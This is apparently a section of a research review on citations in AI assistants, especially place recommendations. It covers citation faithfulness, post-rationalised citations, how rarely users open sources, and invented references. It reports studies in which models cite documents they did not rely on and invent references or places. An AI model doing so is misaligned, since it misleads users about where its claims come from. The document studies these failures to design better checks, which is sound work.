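In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked at where such errors arise in three open-source systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. They used an automated judge to compare sampled sentences with the material each agent had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The judge matched people's labels on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

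For places, this suggests having the model describe each cafe from its own entry before combining the descriptions into an itinerary. The facts and the place ID should stay together at every step. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% with two changes of this kind. They gave the final writer original extracts instead of another agent's notes, and they told it not to use information without a citation.

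### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the claim also depended on the source. Wallat and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 and used the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to fit.

To test for it, they had Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then took a few words for which the model had cited one document, added them to another document, and asked again. When the model repeated those words, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage isn't evidence for anything, so the model seemed to be matching words.

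Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small Qwen model with seven billion parameters and included a control without the added words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

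On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation moved to the altered passage for about 13% of claims overall (9.1%, 14.0% and 14.8% for the individual sets). On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for only 2.9%. Other teams had trained three versions of the model to search for answers and get them right. These versions did no better, presumably because their training never rewarded citing the right passage.

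A model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered passage, since it does contain the words once the researchers have added them. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and didn't check any of the cases by hand. Their model is also far smaller than those behind current assistants, so the 13% is a reason to test an assistant, not an estimate of how it will behave.

A more direct test for places is to change the entry. If Rosa's listing has a closing time of nine, the software can change it to seven in the copy the model receives and ask again. A model that still answers nine isn't relying on the listing. Repeating this with a few hundred entries, one field at a time, would show which facts the model tends to fill in from memory. Opening hours deserve the most attention because they change often.

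For a traveller standing outside the cafe, correctness matters more than faithfulness. Faithfulness matters to the builder because it determines whether a correction to the registry will reach the next user. An assistant that answers from memory should leave out the citation and say that it hasn't checked.

### Finding the pointer before or after writing

An assistant can fetch an entry and write from it, or write first and look for an entry afterwards. Fetching first is better for most place recommendations because the candidates come from the registry, so the model has little opportunity to invent one. The software also has the right identifier before the model starts writing.

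Searching for a source after writing the answer risks matching an invented name to a real place nearby. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added this way unfaithful by design, because the answer was written before the search.

The main advantage of searching for sources after writing is that it works with text from any model. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that such methods need no special training but do need a second round of processing. Citing while writing takes one pass but relies on the model following the required format. *Cite Before You Speak* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that produces its answer and citations together, and reports that this reduced hallucination.

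For high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues instead recommend adding citations after the answer is written. They compared eight methods, nearly all using the same small Llama model. Human reviewers judged 78% of answers correct when citations were added afterwards, compared with 69% when the model cited as it wrote. On a set of factual claims, the most advanced method of citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness, a measure that combines precision and recall, but found only 27% of the expected sources. The equivalent method of citing afterwards scored 75% and found 74%.

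These results don't support inventing first and checking later, because some methods in both groups searched for documents. Adding a search raised the citation correctness of the methods that cite while writing from 27% to 77% on the same set of claims, a bigger change than the choice of when to cite made. The tests also measured whether the system found suitable sources for general claims, which several documents may support equally well, whereas a place recommendation has only one right place to point to.

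Fetching first also leaves out real places that the registry lacks, and it can limit what the model has to choose from. In TRACE, the language model that had to quote reviews chose the right place 38.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the one that didn't have to. The quoting model worked from only ten review sentences, which the software picked by counting shared words, so a better search might recover some of the lost accuracy.

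The assistant can also combine the two approaches by fetching the entry, writing from it and then checking each sentence against it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes an early system, RARR, that looked for evidence after a model had written its answer and edited whatever the evidence didn't support. In the sentence about Rosa's, such a system would keep the wifi and the closing time but delete "quiet" unless it found supporting reviews.

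When the user supplies the name, the assistant has to search for it, but it can still wait until it finds an entry before describing the place. That way, if the search finds nothing, the assistant has no description to withdraw.

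## Whether users follow the pointers

A pointer protects users directly only if they open it and notice when something is wrong. Most people don't open the sources that AI systems cite. None of the studies reported here is about places, so they are indirect evidence about travellers, who have more reason than most people to look at a map.

### How often people open a source

The lowest figure comes from ordinary Google searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. The panel visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview.

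The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, and they collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have cited different pages. The 1% also covers every kind of search, including many that gave people no reason to verify anything.

People who saw an overview also clicked ordinary results less often, on 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without an overview, and they ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%). The differences remained after the researchers controlled for query wording and each person's habits, but this kind of data can't prove that the overview caused them.

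In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 US Chrome users installed an extension that hid AI Overviews for one group and left Google unchanged for another. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by those who couldn't, and were 33% more likely to click nothing. The researchers' later summary for ProMarket, a website about competition policy, revises the two percentages to 39.8% and 34.5%. A traveller who reads a summary is therefore less likely to visit the park authority's page, where the mistake might have become obvious.

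People check references more when asked to judge the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine assistants and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references.

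Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate. The paper's main text doesn't explain whether the rates count answers or individual references. If they count references, the share of answers in which students checked at least one could be well above 12%, because ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions each and showed them ChatGPT's answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. The study defined checking loosely, requiring only that participants move the mouse over a citation, which revealed the web address.

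About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. If everyone had been equally likely to check each answer, about 64% would have checked at least once, so some people evidently check much more than others. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a stronger version of this pattern in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults difficult general-knowledge questions along with an AI's answers, half of which came with three links. People clicked a link in 22–28% of the tasks with links, but 189 people never clicked and 45 clicked every time.

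| Study | Who | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 US adults using Google normally | Clicking one of the first three cited links | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging ChatGPT's answers | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
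| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults answering hard questions | Clicking at least one of three links | 22–28% of tasks |

People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing data suggests. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 39 said they never verify an answer, 14 said they always do, and the other 947 fell in between. The two findings are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in 100 can honestly report checking some of the time.

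### One false recommendation, 1,000 people

Suppose an assistant recommends Weldborough Hot Springs to 1,000 people and attaches a link. If 1% open it, 990 people don't see the source. If 12% open it, 880 don't.

Even users who open the link may not detect the error. If it leads to the Tasmania Tours article, the source supports the false claim that the springs exist. If it leads to the Weldborough Hotel's listing, the user has to notice that the entry is for a hotel, and someone who only wants directions may not. A dead link is easier to notice, but users may assume the website is temporarily down.

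In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source often still got the answer wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still ended up with the AI's wrong answer, even though the links were all real and mostly accurate and each question had only two possible answers. Some of the 12.8-point difference may come from differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't, rather than from clicking itself.

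Here is what those rates would mean for the 1,000 people:

| Share who open the link | Open it | Open it and get the right answer | Extra right answers from opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 12% | 120 | 44 | 15 |
| 28% | 280 | 104 | 36 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 370 | 128 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for questions like these, because they are calculated as if clicking caused the whole difference. The earlier canyon example used an assumed 80% chance that a software lookup exposes an invented place. At that rate, the lookup would protect an average of 800 of the 1,000 people, whether or not any of them clicked.

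The 37% may not apply to places. One of the questions in the experiment was whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, and a person may need to read a whole article to answer it. A map that shows a village and no spring is quicker to understand. But the links in the experiment were accurate, while a page about an invented place may be inaccurate.

Checking also takes time. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes a text editor with a built-in tool for verifying AI-written facts, and users took an average of 44 seconds per check. If all 1,000 recipients spent that long on the link, they would spend about 12 hours in total on a check that software could have done once.

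### Academic references that nobody looked up

An academic reference, like a place recommendation, implies that something exists, and anyone can check by searching for the paper's title or identifier. Authors and reviewers also have a professional duty to get references right. If they often don't check, it would be optimistic to expect people choosing a place to swim to check more often.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models invented between 14% and 95% of the references. The researchers then checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and found about 740 invalid ones in 604 papers (1.07%). On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

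AI may not have invented all of these references. Papers from 2020 had invalid references too, and 135 of the total cited real works with badly wrong details. The other 600 or so were untraceable, though some may be real documents that no index lists.

The researchers also surveyed academics about their habits and received 94 valid responses:

- 41.5% copy reference entries into their papers without checking them.
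- 17.3% of those who use AI cite papers it suggests without reading them.
- 76.7% of the 30 reviewers don't check references thoroughly.
- 80% of the reviewers have never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents called invented references a major problem or a critical crisis, so ignorance of the problem doesn't explain this. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, in which respondents probably overstate how careful they are. For example, 86.7% reported verifying references, which is hard to reconcile with the first item on the list.

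Lack of time is a more likely explanation. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey of 203 reviewers in which 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations and 47.3% said that checking takes a lot of mental effort. Travellers have a stronger personal reason to check than reviewers do, because they could lose a day looking for a hot spring that doesn't exist, whereas a fake reference usually does the reviewer no harm.

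### Making the check easier

People may check much more when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. Each verdict had two documents beside it, and participants could open either one on the same page with a single click. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

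In earlier experiments that linked to outside websites, people clicked only 10–28% of the time. The difference is large, but the studies used different tasks. Participants in the later study knew that their job was to evaluate the AI, and the documents were the obvious place to start. The result shows that people will read evidence under favourable conditions, but not how much of the increase came from not having to visit another website.

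In the same experiment's randomised comparison, 83% of people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who also got a written explanation. A travel assistant's fluent paragraph about a canyon could similarly make people less likely to open the map.

Participants also accepted some of the AI's mistakes despite having easy access to evidence. They chose to use its verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73.4% when it was right.

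*Althea* (2026) compares an interface that guided people step by step through verifying a claim with one that gave them a summary. The guided group used an average of 4.0 of the five available checking strategies, against 3.1 for the summary group, and made about twice as many checks per claim (5.5 against 2.6). Few people planning a lunch stop would go through five steps, though, and more steps don't necessarily catch more errors.

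People say they prefer evidence they can see without leaving the page. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users, who tended to prefer a dropdown inside the answer to a pop-up, and liked seeing the exact passage that supported a claim. One said she probably wouldn't do the extra work of checking a source if she was in a rush. Of the 203 reviewers, 28 asked for features such as a pop-up card or sidebar showing the cited source. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study also hovered over references more often than they clicked them.

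None of the studies reported here tested a map thumbnail, but it is still worth trying. Google's display rules let an app hide its sources behind a single tap, but an assistant could show the matched entry's name, type and position beside the recommendation. A user would then see "Weldborough Hotel" next to a sentence about hot springs without opening anything.

A builder could test whether previews help people catch invented places by mixing a few into the recommendations and giving one group ordinary links and another group previews. If 12% of people open a link and 37% of those notice the problem, about 4% of the first group will catch each fake. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%, the test would need about 550 people per group. The builder should tell participants which places were fake as soon as they finish, before anyone sets out for one.

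### Trust without scrutiny

Attaching a pointer to a false claim could do more harm than giving no pointer if pointers make people more trusting without making them more careful. The best evidence for this comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), in which 4,927 US adults saw AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccines. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken and invented references raised trust as much as valid ones did.

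Trust rose by a statistically significant amount on only three of the nine questions when each was taken separately. But the average result is a problem for any assistant that attaches links without testing them.

Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust even when they had picked the links at random from other people's questions, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Participants who checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). Participants who checked citations were less trusting in general, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, since sceptical people are probably more likely to check.

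Citations seem to be a weak sign of accuracy, so the extra trust seems unjustified. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six chatbots on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, but was third in accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of answers and was fifth in accuracy at 85.0%. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship, but users can't assume that a chatbot that cites sources more often is more reliable.

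The claim that scrutiny doesn't increase is less certain. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers. Some of the extra clicks may have occurred only because there was more to click on. Invalid references were as persuasive as valid ones, so the extra attention doesn't seem to have helped people tell them apart.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources did make people less likely to agree with the AI's wrong answers. When the answer came without an explanation, 78.2% of people agreed with it if it had no sources and 68.2% if it had them. With an explanation, sources lowered agreement from 82.8% to 76.9%. The most likely reason for the better result is that these links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas many of Li and Aral's were not. The objection, though strong against untested links, is therefore much weaker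 against links that software has already checked.

Pointers may also reassure users only slightly. In the experiment that accompanied their survey, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots had factuality indicators, such as source icons or a label showing the AI's confidence. The indicators had only small effects on trust, and those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants couldn't click the icons in a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether the icons would have led people to check.

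The study shows that people are poor at detecting errors by reading alone. Participants rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the incorrect ones 3.63, even though the incorrect gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Readers would probably rate a plausible description of an invented hot spring at least as highly.

Warning labels don't solve the problem either. When Li and Aral highlighted the uncertain parts of an AI's answer, people trusted the answer less but also clicked less. A label such as "unconfirmed" may stop some people from travelling to a place, but a builder shouldn't count on it to make them investigate.

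### Whether low checking rates matter

Even if few users check, one of them might report the error and protect everyone else. How likely this is depends on how many people see the same mistake. If N people see it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − o × n × r)^N

where o is the share who open the pointer, n is the share of those who notice the error, and r is the share of those who report it. With 1,000 people and n at 37%, the chances are:

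| Share of people who notice and then report it | If 1% open the link | If 12% open the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 36% |
| 10% | 31% | 99% |

The reporting rates are assumptions, but Xu and colleagues' survey gives some idea of what people do about suspicious references. In the survey, 44.4% chose to ignore them or verify them privately. The majority say they would do more than that, but errors still spread. One paper's title appeared with the same mistake in 16 other papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied the wrong version.

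The Weldborough case is also discouraging. People at the local hotel asked about the springs every day, but the earliest known news report came about six months after the article.

Everyone who read that article saw the same false claim, but an assistant writes a new answer for each user, so the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" may have appeared on only a few screens. If ten people see an invented place, the chance that any of them reports it is about 4%, even at the higher rates in the table. Relying on a few careful users therefore works best for errors that many people see, and badly for errors about obscure places, where a mistake can be most dangerous.

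A better reply to the objection is that software can follow a pointer even if no user does. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that searched academic databases and the web for each of the 2.2 million references. It flagged 2,530, about one in 870, and people had to check only those. Checking them still took a team of 16 about a month. At that pace, checking every reference by hand would have taken more than 70 years.

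Only about 29% of the flagged references were invalid, so deleting every reference the software couldn't find would usually have been a mistake. Likewise, a place missing from a registry may still exist. The software also compared only titles, so it could show that a paper exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Despite these limits, this reply has the most evidence behind it, and it works even if the user never sees the identifier.

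Travellers may also check a place without clicking the assistant's link, because they need a map to get there. In Warren and colleagues' survey of chatbot users, looking for more information online was among the most common ways of verifying an answer. But fewer respondents rated it important to know when the AI was unsure for everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning (59%) than for health advice (79%). None of the studies measured how many people look up a recommended place on a map, or whether they do it before paying.

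The known cases suggest that people can check a map too late, or be wrongly reassured by it. The tourists in Peru had already paid for transport when the guide met them. The drivers who made a detour to Weldborough were heading for a real village, which any map would have shown.
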